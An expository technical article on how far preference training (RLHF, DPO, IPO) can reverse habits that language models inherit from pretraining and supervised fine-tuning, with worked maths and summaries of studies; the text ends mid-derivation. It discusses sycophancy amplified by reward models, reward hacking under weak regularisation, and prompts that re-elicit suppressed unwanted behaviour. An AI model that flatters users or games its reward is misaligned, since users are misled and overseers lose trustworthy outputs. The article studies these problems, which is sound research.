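# How far preference training can overturn dispositions inherited from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

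## The training stages and four meanings of "overturn"

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and adjust the model towards the better one. By then the model has learned to predict enormous amounts of text and to imitate example answers. Both stages give it habits, such as how readily it refuses requests, which side it tends to take on political questions, and whether it corrects users' factual errors. A stable habit that shows across many prompts is a disposition. The question is whether preference training can reverse these inherited dispositions or mostly changes how often they show.

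*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from a 2017 experiment, in which people compared clips of an agent playing Atari games, to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed. Developers used the method early on to make assistants harmless as well as helpful. This works only as far as the training can displace any harmful tendencies the model already had.

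### From raw text to preferences

A user might ask, "Since the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, how wide is it?" One answer corrects the mistake and then gives the width. Another gives the width without correcting the mistake and adds that the wall must look striking from the Moon.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The training text also contains the Great Wall myth many times, sometimes as fact and sometimes with a correction, so the base model can produce either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar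 case to explain why a further stage is needed, because a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds but should not assert it half the time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token objective as before but usually computing the loss only on the answer's tokens. InstructGPT used roughly ten thousand examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. The model will now answer the question about the wall. Whether it corrects the user depends on the example answers to similar prompts and on what it learned in pretraining, because SFT never shows it a bad answer marked as bad.

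In preference training, a rater, human or machine, compares the two answers about the wall and picks the correction. The model then trains on both answers, with the correction marked as preferred.

Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the open Olmo 3 models, lists the stages for the version that answers directly: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, two rounds of SFT, preference training, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes base-model training as a series of stages with different data and learning rates. Some 2026 recipes also train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. An "inherited" disposition can therefore come from any of several earlier stages,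 and stages after preference training can change it again.

Not every bad habit is inherited, either. Agreeing with users' mistakes is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Lambert points out that preference data can reinforce sycophancy when raters reward support over accuracy. The wall example assumes that the habit was there before any rater saw an answer.

### The probability of a whole answer

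A language model gives probabilities to single tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in view:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, t₁ to tₙ are the answer's tokens, π is the model, and the bar means "given".

Products like this get small very fast. If tokens have a probability of about 0.37 on average, a thousand-token answer has a probability near 10⁻⁴³⁴, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Taking logarithms avoids this by turning the product into a sum. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A token of probability 0.37 contributes about −1 nat.

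Now suppose the correcting answer about the wall has 60 tokens and the agreeing answer has 40, with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token in both. Their total log-probabilities are −60 and −40 nats. This 20-nat gap makes the agreeing answer about 485 million times more likely, purely because it is shorter. Two answers of equal length can also differ by 20 nats if each has 200 tokens and their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1 nats.

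Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore also report a version normalised for length, which amounts to comparing the average log-probability per token. The two answers about the wall tie on that measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to sample text from the normalised probabilities, so the measure may be a poor guide to what the model will write.

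At −40 nats, though, no user will ever see that exact agreeing answer. How often users see the model accept the mistake rather than correct it depends on the combined probability of all answers that accept it, in any wording, relative to that of all answers that correct it. Comparing two particular strings is at best a proxy for this.

### From comparisons to a training objective

To learn from comparisons, one needs some account of how they come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that judges favour the higher score, with some noise:

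P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

P is the probability that a judge picks the first answer over the second. In training data, y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ is the one the judge rejected. The score of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, P is 50%, and if the first answer scores 2 points higher, P is about 88%.

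RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first estimates these scores. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and fit this reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the collected pairs. Then they train the language model itself to do the following:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over prompts x from a training set and answers y that the current model π writes to them. r is now the fitted reward model. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that π writes. β is a positive number that sets how strongly this distance is penalized, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref. With β at 0.1, an answer whose log-probability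 is 10 nats higher under π than under π_ref loses one point of reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the language model could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Both reasons are good, but the penalty also builds a preference for inherited behaviour into the objective, because it is largest when the model writes what the SFT model would almost never have written.

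Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective's exact solution, which lets one write the reward as a log-ratio between the trained model and the reference, and it puts that log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss, which training makes as small as it can, is:

loss = −E[log σ(β × log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β × log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

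The symbols keep their meanings, except that E now averages over a dataset of prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become than it was under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. DPO keeps the model close to its starting point through β, since a larger β magnifies both shifts and so makes the loss level off after a smaller change.

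The loss measures shifts from the reference model, so it can fall while the wrong answer stays likelier than the right one. Chen and colleagues show this by regrouping the terms inside σ into β times the sum of two log-ratios. Training can change the first, log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)). The second, the reference log-ratio log(π_ref(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)), is fixed. In the wall example it is 20, because the reference model puts the agreeing answer 20 nats ahead. At the start the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then raises the correction's log-probability from −60 to −55 and lowers the agreeing answer's from −40 to −45, the loss at β = 0.1 drops to 0.31, but the agreeing answer is still about 22,000 times likelier than the correction. The loss can fall even if the correction becomes less likely, as long as the agreeing answer's log-probability falls by more.

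RLHF and DPO usually also differ in where the answers come from. RLHF is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained writes the answers, the reward model scores them, and the model writes new answers after each update. Ordinary DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which may come from the SFT model, as in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, or from other models. For Olmo 3, according to Lambert, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Many people also call data "on-policy" if it came from the checkpoint just before preference training, even when it stays fixed afterwards. Some variants of DPO sample new answers during training, so DPO does not require a fixed dataset.

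Both sources of answers have weaknesses when the goal is to reverse a disposition. On-policy training can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes. If the SFT model corrects the user once in a thousand answers, a batch of 64 samples will contain no correction to reinforce about 94% of the time. Offline data can include the correction from the first step, but the model may never have written that text itself, and making it more likely may have little effect on the answers the model does produce.

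### Four claims in one word

A developer who has trained a model on thousands of pairs like the one about the wall might announce that the training overturned the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users. The announcement could mean any of these:

1. Ranking: the model now gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one.
2. Tested behaviour: on the prompts the developer tries, the model now usually corrects the user.
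3. Transfer: it also does so in contexts unlike those of training and testing.
4. Permanence: the old tendency is gone, and it does not come back after a little further training.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as this example with invented numbers shows. Before training, the model agrees with the user's mistake on 60% of test prompts, all of them short factual questions in English. After training, it ranks 95% of held-out pairs correctly and agrees with the mistake on only 4% of the test prompts, so both its ranking and its tested behaviour have changed a lot. But when a user who claims to be a doctor brings up a wrong dosage thirty messages into a friendly conversation and repeats it when challenged, the model gives in about half the time, so the change did not transfer to conversations like this. The change is also not permanent, because agreement on the original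 test prompts rises to 50% after a company fine-tunes the model on a few hundred of its customer-service transcripts, none of which contains a factual error.

This outcome is not surprising, because the pairs train the model's answers to short factual questions. A model can learn to correct people in that setting while whatever produced the agreement stays in place. This is suppression, which means that the behaviour has become rare where people tested for it but the model can still easily produce it. Removal requires both transfer and permanence, so the behaviour must not return in new contexts or after a little more training.

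Even a model's ranking of two answers can be inconsistent with its tested behaviour. A model might correct users in nearly every answer it writes but still rank the pair about the wall wrongly, because the agreeing answer is 20 tokens shorter. Or it might rank that pair correctly but still agree with users, using different wording from the agreeing answer in the pair.

Each meaning also calls for different evidence. Measuring ranking requires only a set of answer pairs and the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that a model orders correctly its ranking accuracy, and they say explicitly that they do not offer it as a measure of model quality. Mathematical arguments about the objective and the loss also bear most directly on claims about ranking, since both concern the probabilities of answers.

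Measuring tested behaviour requires sampling a model's answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at successive points in training, sampled five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Controlled experiments like this, and comparisons of released models before and after preference training, are the main evidence here. A more common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. It is weak evidence about any one disposition, because a model can win by writing more clearly while still agreeing with every mistake in the prompts.

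Testing for transfer requires prompts that differ from the training data, so it is difficult when a company has not published that data. If a released model corrects users in Swahili, an outsider cannot tell whether the correction transferred or the developer trained for it.

The direct test of permanence is to train the model a little more, on something harmless or on the old behaviour, and see how much of the old behaviour returns. Studies of a network's internals give indirect evidence. If the computations behind the old behaviour are still intact, suppression is more likely, though the model may no longer use them. Evidence on how little training it takes to turn a base model into an assistant is also indirect, since a change that took little training may take little to undo. No test can show that a behaviour will never return, and any model would learn to flatter if trained on enough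 examples of flattery. It is more informative to compare the retrained model with one that never had the habit. If the retrained model picks it up much faster, some of the habit was still there.

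## What the training objective permits in theory

The RLHF objective has an exact solution for an idealised model that can give any probability to any answer, regardless of its architecture or the length of training. The solution shows that training could reverse a large amount of inherited behaviour if the objective were the only limit. With β at 0.1, a 61% majority of raters favouring the right answer is enough to overturn an inherited hundredfold preference for the wrong one.

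### The exact solution

For each prompt x, the best possible distribution over answers is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is therefore its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before normalisation.

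Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this in a few lines. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different from the ones here.) Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x). If one puts this expression for the reward into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves:

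E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The solution treats each prompt separately. The objective averages over training prompts, so it does not constrain the model's behaviour on prompts that never appear in training. That behaviour depends on how the training generalises, which the formula does not describe.

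### When a pair changes order

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π*(y⁻ | x)) = [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]/β − log(π_ref(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x))

The last term is the reference log-ratio. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, the order flips when the reward gap exceeds β times that log-ratio. In the Great Wall example, the agreeing answer starts 20 nats ahead of the correction, so at β = 0.1 the correction needs a reward more than 2 points higher.

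Chen and colleagues state the result in terms of raters. If s is the share of raters who prefer y⁺, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then the reward gap is log(s/(1 − s)) and the optimum satisfies:

π*(y⁺ | x)/π*(y⁻ | x) = [π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

This gives the majority a correction needs before the optimum ranks it first:

| Reference log-ratio | Rejected answer's initial advantage | Share needed, β = 0.01 | Share needed, β = 0.1 | Share needed, β = 0.5 |
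|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 nats | 100 times likelier | 51% | 61% | 91% |
| 20 nats | 485 million times likelier | 55% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ times likelier | 62% | 99.3% | all but about 1 in 70 billion |

At β = 0.1, near-unanimous raters can reverse even a very large initial advantage. At β = 0.5, no real group of people could agree consistently enough to reverse the 50-nat pair, although the objective still sets no hard limit.

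The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and true rater shares, but the second assumption is hard to meet in practice. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets have only one rater per pair or publish only the majority choice. They warn against treating a single vote as a share of 100%, since a second rater might have disagreed. With a 100% share, the formula gives infinite odds for the preferred answer, at any β and from any starting point. But on a pair with one recorded preference, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so in principle enough training would flip any pair.

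Chen and colleagues also used the formula to calculate what share of pairs four released models would have ranked correctly if training had reached the objective's optimum. On validation data from the AlpacaFarm preference dataset, the median share over a range of β values was 93% to 99%, depending on the model. With the least favourable β, it fell as low as 67% for one model. The measured accuracies were far lower, so the objective's optimum can't account for most of the failures.

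### From single answers to a behaviour

The same arithmetic applies to a whole class of answers. Suppose the reference model agrees with mistaken users 90% of the time, odds of 9 to 1, and every agreeing answer gets one point less reward than every other answer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by e⁻¹⁰, reducing them to about 0.0004 to 1, so it agrees about 0.04% of the time. A developer who tried a thousand such prompts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no agreement.

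This is a complete reversal on tested behaviour, but the probability of the original behaviour is still above zero and will remain so as long as rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token nonzero probability.

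Training divided the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so the ratios between those probabilities are unchanged. On the rare occasions when the new model agrees with a mistake, it therefore produces the various agreeing answers in the same proportions as the old model did. This is pure suppression, because training has changed only how often the behaviour appears.

### When the reward favours the habit

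All this assumed that the reward counted against agreement. Shapira and colleagues ask what happens when it might not. Let g(x, y) be any bounded measure of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. They show that its average changes by exactly:

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

The averages are over the answers that π* and the reference model write to prompt x, and the covariance on the right is over the reference model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers with the feature tend to get larger exponential weights than answers without it. The reference model's answers and the reward are therefore enough to tell whether the feature will become more or less common at the optimum.

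For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes:

change in probability = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split and tiny when it nearly always does the same thing. When pressure is weak, meaning β is large compared with the differences in reward, the probability of agreeing changes by roughly p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward, divided by β. With a penalty of 1 for agreeing and β at 10, a 50% rate of agreement falls to 47.5%, but a 99% rate falls only to 98.9%.

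Shapira and colleagues infer that a model which is confident regardless of what the user believes will hardly drift towards agreement. This holds when training pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, such as a low β, the other factors in the formula can make up for a small p(1 − p), so training can reverse even a near-certain disposition. With a penalty of 1 and β at 0.1, the 99% habit falls to about 0.4% at the optimum.

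Strong pressure can reverse the effect of weak pressure. In a case modelled on one of their counterexamples, every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of corrections score 0, and the remaining 1% are superb and score 3. Agreement has the higher mean reward, so weak pressure makes it more common. At β = 0.1, however, the weight of each superb correction is multiplied by e³⁰ and that of each agreeing answer by only e¹⁰, so nearly all answers become corrections, even if the model began by agreeing 90% of the time. This reversal depends on the reward model giving the rare superb answers a high score.

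#### Where the reward gap comes from

In RLHF, the reward comes from raters' choices, and optimisation acts on any bias in it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices exactly, the mean reward for agreeing answers minus that for correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but a tenth is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons across the ten, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation pressure would reduce agreement. If the model fits badly, the average log-odds may not even have the same sign as the reward gap, unless the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

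Shapira and colleagues tested how often the reward favours agreement in practice. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with three open reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar proportions for all three reward models.

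They then sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward favoured it and decreased on the others. Their theorem for best-of-N predicts a pattern like this. If U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection changes the average of g by N × Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)). This formula is exact for best-of-N and does not assume an ideal optimum. Unlike the KL-penalised optimum, best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. With N at 64, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers can reach at most about 6%, however much the reward favours it.

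In a separate check, a released model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) from the same SFT model agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model did. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because it compares only one pair of models.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect a preference for encouraging language, since the two instructions probably produced answers that differ in tone as well as content, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more preference training reduces sycophancy. On many of these prompts, a perfect optimiser with a weak penalty on distance from the starting model would increase it.

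A developer who can reliably detect agreement can prevent training from increasing it by subtracting β × log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. This is the smallest correction that prevents an increase, and it returns agreement to exactly its rate in the reference model. Reducing agreement below that rate would take a larger penalty. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, and they expect that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

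### Moving the reference

Developers can also get around a strong penalty by moving the point from which it measures distance. After one round of training they make the new model the reference, and then they train again on the same reward. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the factors multiply:

- after one round, π₁ ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β)
- after two rounds, π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(2r/β)
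- after n rounds, πₙ ∝ π_ref × exp(n × r/β)

Suppose each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference. If the preferred answer starts 10 nats behind the other in log-probability, and its reward advantage divided by β is 2 nats, the first round cuts the deficit to 8 nats and the fifth makes the two answers equally likely. After the sixth, the preferred answer is 2 nats ahead, or about seven times as likely as the other. A large β therefore limits how far the model moves in any one round, but not where it ends up if the rounds continue.

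Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that n rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by n. In theory, then, a weaker penalty could achieve anything that resetting the reference does. In the example of the 90% habit, a second round would reduce agreement from 400 cases in a million to about 19 in a billion, which suppresses the habit much further but still doesn't eliminate it.

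### Why a low probability is not removal

Nineteen in a billion sounds as good as gone. The trouble is that a language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, and a behaviour that is rare after one prompt may be common after another. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

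P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before the model reads a prompt. The prompt acts as evidence of which component is producing the text. If it is far more likely under P₋ than under P₊, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards P₋, and that weight can rise from a tiny w to nearly one.

To measure behaviour, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two components remain distinguishable: on text typical of P₋, their predictions keep differing by an average of more than d nats per sentence, no matter how long the text gets. It follows that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and that this prompt need not be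 longer than

(1/d) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. The weight w enters only through its logarithm. If training makes the bad component e¹⁰ times rarer, as in the first suppression example, the bound grows by 10/d sentences, which is two sentences when d is 5. Wolf and colleagues' rough estimates for Llama models put d between 5 and 20. Only a weight of exactly zero would escape the theorem.

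How much this result applies to real models depends on its assumptions. Any distribution can be split into two components, so the split alone assumes little. The stronger assumption is that w stays fixed for texts of every length while P₋ remains bad in every context. If training lowered the log-probability of each bad sentence by 10 nats in every context, including long and hostile ones, the total reduction would be 50 nats after five bad sentences in a row and 100 after ten. No fixed positive w would fit such a model with the original P₋, so the theorem would not apply to that split. The exact optimum of the training objective would behave this way in any context where training penalised the behaviour. The theorem applies when training lowers a behaviour's overall weight but leaves the model's response to unusual contexts mostly unchanged, which makes permanence and transfer harder to separate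 than they seem.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so their experiments use separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. The behaviour score covers only the next sentence, and real behaviour is often too ambiguous for a single number. They prove that a suitable prompt exists but don't estimate how often an ordinary user would write one. Even so, in their tests on Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences of context brought back the unwanted behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted.

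Wolf and colleagues also estimated that d was about five times as large for the RLHF model as for the pretrained one, on both behaviours they tried. If that is right, RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for the context to single out, which could cancel part of the benefit. They used stand-ins for the true components, so the evidence is only suggestive, and they leave the idea as a conjecture.

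### From the optimum to a trained model

In practice nobody computes the optimum, because nobody can list every possible answer. RLHF instead uses sampled answers to estimate how to adjust the model, which changes how difficult a reversal is. In the exact solution, the reward gap needed to flip a pair is proportional to the reference log-ratio, so a 20-nat deficit requires only twice the gap of a 10-nat one. When the model has to write an answer before training can reinforce it, the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the answer's log-probability falls. An answer with a log-probability of −10 nats comes up about once in 22,000 samples, and one at −20 nats about once in 485 million.

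*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a guarantee for a variant of policy-gradient training (reinforcement learning that adjusts the model directly towards rewarded answers) on tasks with one correct response. The number of iterations needed is inversely proportional to the base model's likelihood of that response. A disposition such as correcting users can appear in countless wordings, so many dispositions should be easier to reach than this single-answer result suggests.

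A good starting probability doesn't guarantee success either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case with one prompt where the base model already gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. They train it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using exact gradients to eliminate sampling noise. In the first phase, the average reward rises at every step, but the best answer becomes exponentially unlikely because probability moves from bad answers to middling ones. Almost no training signal then favors the best answer, so recovery can take exponentially many steps.

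A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get near the best achievable reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the collapse has happened. Resetting the reference model each round helps because each round can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the model keeps producing best answers at least half as often as the base model did. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) reports that each round, if solved exactly, also makes useful answers more likely to appear among the next round's samples. The collapse is a constructed worst case in a much simpler model than a transformer, so it shows that this failure is possible but does not show how often it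 happens.

Some evidence suggests that resetting the reference model during training, rather than keeping it fixed, matters for language models. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A Pythia model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after ordinary training with a fixed reference model, and 78.1% with resets. No single value of β matched the resets, although the optima are equivalent in theory. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did not benefit, scoring 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

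The exact solution also assumes the reward is accurate, but lowering β or adding rounds moves the model away from the answers for which that is true. Ackermann and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained the same size of Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using another language model as the judge. The trained model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with a KL penalty but fell to 1.9% without any regularisation.

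## Do trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

The models that researchers have tested often do not rank the preferred answer higher. Most pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order before preference training stay in that order afterward, even when they are in the training data. This is weaker evidence about dispositions than it seems, because a model almost never writes either answer word for word, so its behaviour can change a lot while few pairs change order. Training can also make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other while making both less likely overall, which shifts probability to text that no rater judged.

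### Rankings before and after training

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for open models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Gemma, using a thousand examples from each of six preference datasets. Four of the models had been preference-trained: Zephyr 7B DPO, Tülu 2 7B DPO, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, these four ranked the preferred answer higher in only 40% to 42% of pairs. With length normalisation, they did so in 53% to 54%, slightly better than guessing.

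The models' accuracy was well below their idealised accuracy, which is what they would reach at the objective's exact optimum. The gap to the median idealised accuracy was smallest for Gemma with length normalisation, at 19 percentage points (54% against 73%), and largest for Llama 2 Chat without it, at 59 points (40% against 99%).

But the idealised figures are probably too high, because they rest on four raters per pair and Chen and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement. If 90% of people prefer an answer, four randomly chosen raters will all choose it about two-thirds of the time. At β = 0.1, a 99.9% majority can overturn an initial deficit of 69 nats, but a 90% majority can overturn only 22.

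Comparing the same models before and after training needs no assumption about raters. These are the AlpacaFarm results for three of them:

| Model | Normalised, before | Normalised, after | Not normalised, before | Not normalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (SFT to DPO) | 54.5% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Tülu 2 7B (SFT to DPO) | 53.2% | 53.4% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B (base to Chat) | 53.0% | 53.4% | 42.1% | 40.2% |

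No figure changed by as much as two points. Without length normalisation, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 40.2%, the same as Llama 2 Chat. Since this measure gives both models the same score, it clearly doesn't capture most of what makes a good assistant.

Results were similar on the other datasets, except for a synthetic one of model-written answers. On UltraFeedback, where a model has to put four answers in exactly the right order, no model beat the 4.2% expected from random guessing. On the synthetic dataset, most models exceeded 85% with length normalisation, but base models did nearly as well as tuned ones, so preference training doesn't explain the high accuracy.

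When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train several pretrained models on the preferred answers, ranking accuracy hardly rose either. They don't find this surprising, since SFT gives a model no information about which answers are worse.

### Why most pairs keep their order

The released models may never have trained on these pairs, so Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each and tracked 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe most fully, the loss fell steadily. But at the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially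 only long after the model had begun to overfit.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss at which a pair flips. If the reference log-ratio is c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if:

DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(β × c)

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. At β = 0.1, a pair with a log-ratio of 10 nats flips when its loss falls to 0.313, but a pair with a log-ratio of 50 nats flips only at 0.0067. The Great Wall pair has a log-ratio of 20 nats, so it flips at 0.127. In the earlier example, where each answer moved by 5 nats, its loss had fallen only to 0.31, so it had not flipped.

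Chen and colleagues conclude that a small mistake in the reference model's ranking can be enough to keep DPO from ever correcting the order. The theorem alone doesn't show this, because it is an algebraic restatement of the loss, and the tiny target losses make reversing the order look harder than it is. Reversing a 50-nat pair takes a shift five times as large as reversing a 10-nat pair, although the target loss is 47 times smaller. If both answers in the 50-nat pair have 200 tokens, raising the preferred answer's average log-probability per token by 0.125 nats and lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount is enough. With β at 0.01, the target loss for the same pair is 0.47, which looks much easier to reach.

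The training signal does fade as a pair approaches the flip, however. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". DPO multiplies each pair's contribution to the update by a weight:

weight = σ(−β × (m + c))

Here m is the current value of log(π(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁻ | x)), which is negative while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. At the start, m = −c and the weight is 0.5. In their example, β is 1, the reference model has the wrong answer 3 nats ahead, and training has cut the lead to 1 nat. The weight is now 0.119, so the pair has lost three quarters of its influence while still in the wrong order. At β = 0.1 the weight shrinks as follows:

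| Rejected answer's initial lead | Loss at the flip | Weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Thousands of other pairs affect the same parameters, and pairs that haven't improved yet get more weight in the updates. The model may therefore make little further progress on a pair once it is halfway to reversing its ranking.

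A popular variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), can't flip such pairs even at zero loss. Its target is a fixed improvement of 1/(2β) nats over the reference model, where β is again the strength of the pull. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so a pair that starts 10 nats in the wrong direction is still wrong by 5 nats when training reaches the target. Chen and colleagues suggest a larger margin, or one that depends on how wrong the reference model was.

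### Dropping the reference where it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a better reference model avoids the problem. They used the training pairs of UltraFeedback and three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, an SFT model, and one further trained with SimPO, a preference method that compares length-normalised probabilities and uses no reference model. The stronger versions made fewer errors, but even the SimPO model ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly by total probability.

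They propose to keep the reference log-ratio only where the reference model is right. In DPO's loss, they replace c with the smaller of c and zero:

loss = −log σ(β × (m + min(0, c)))

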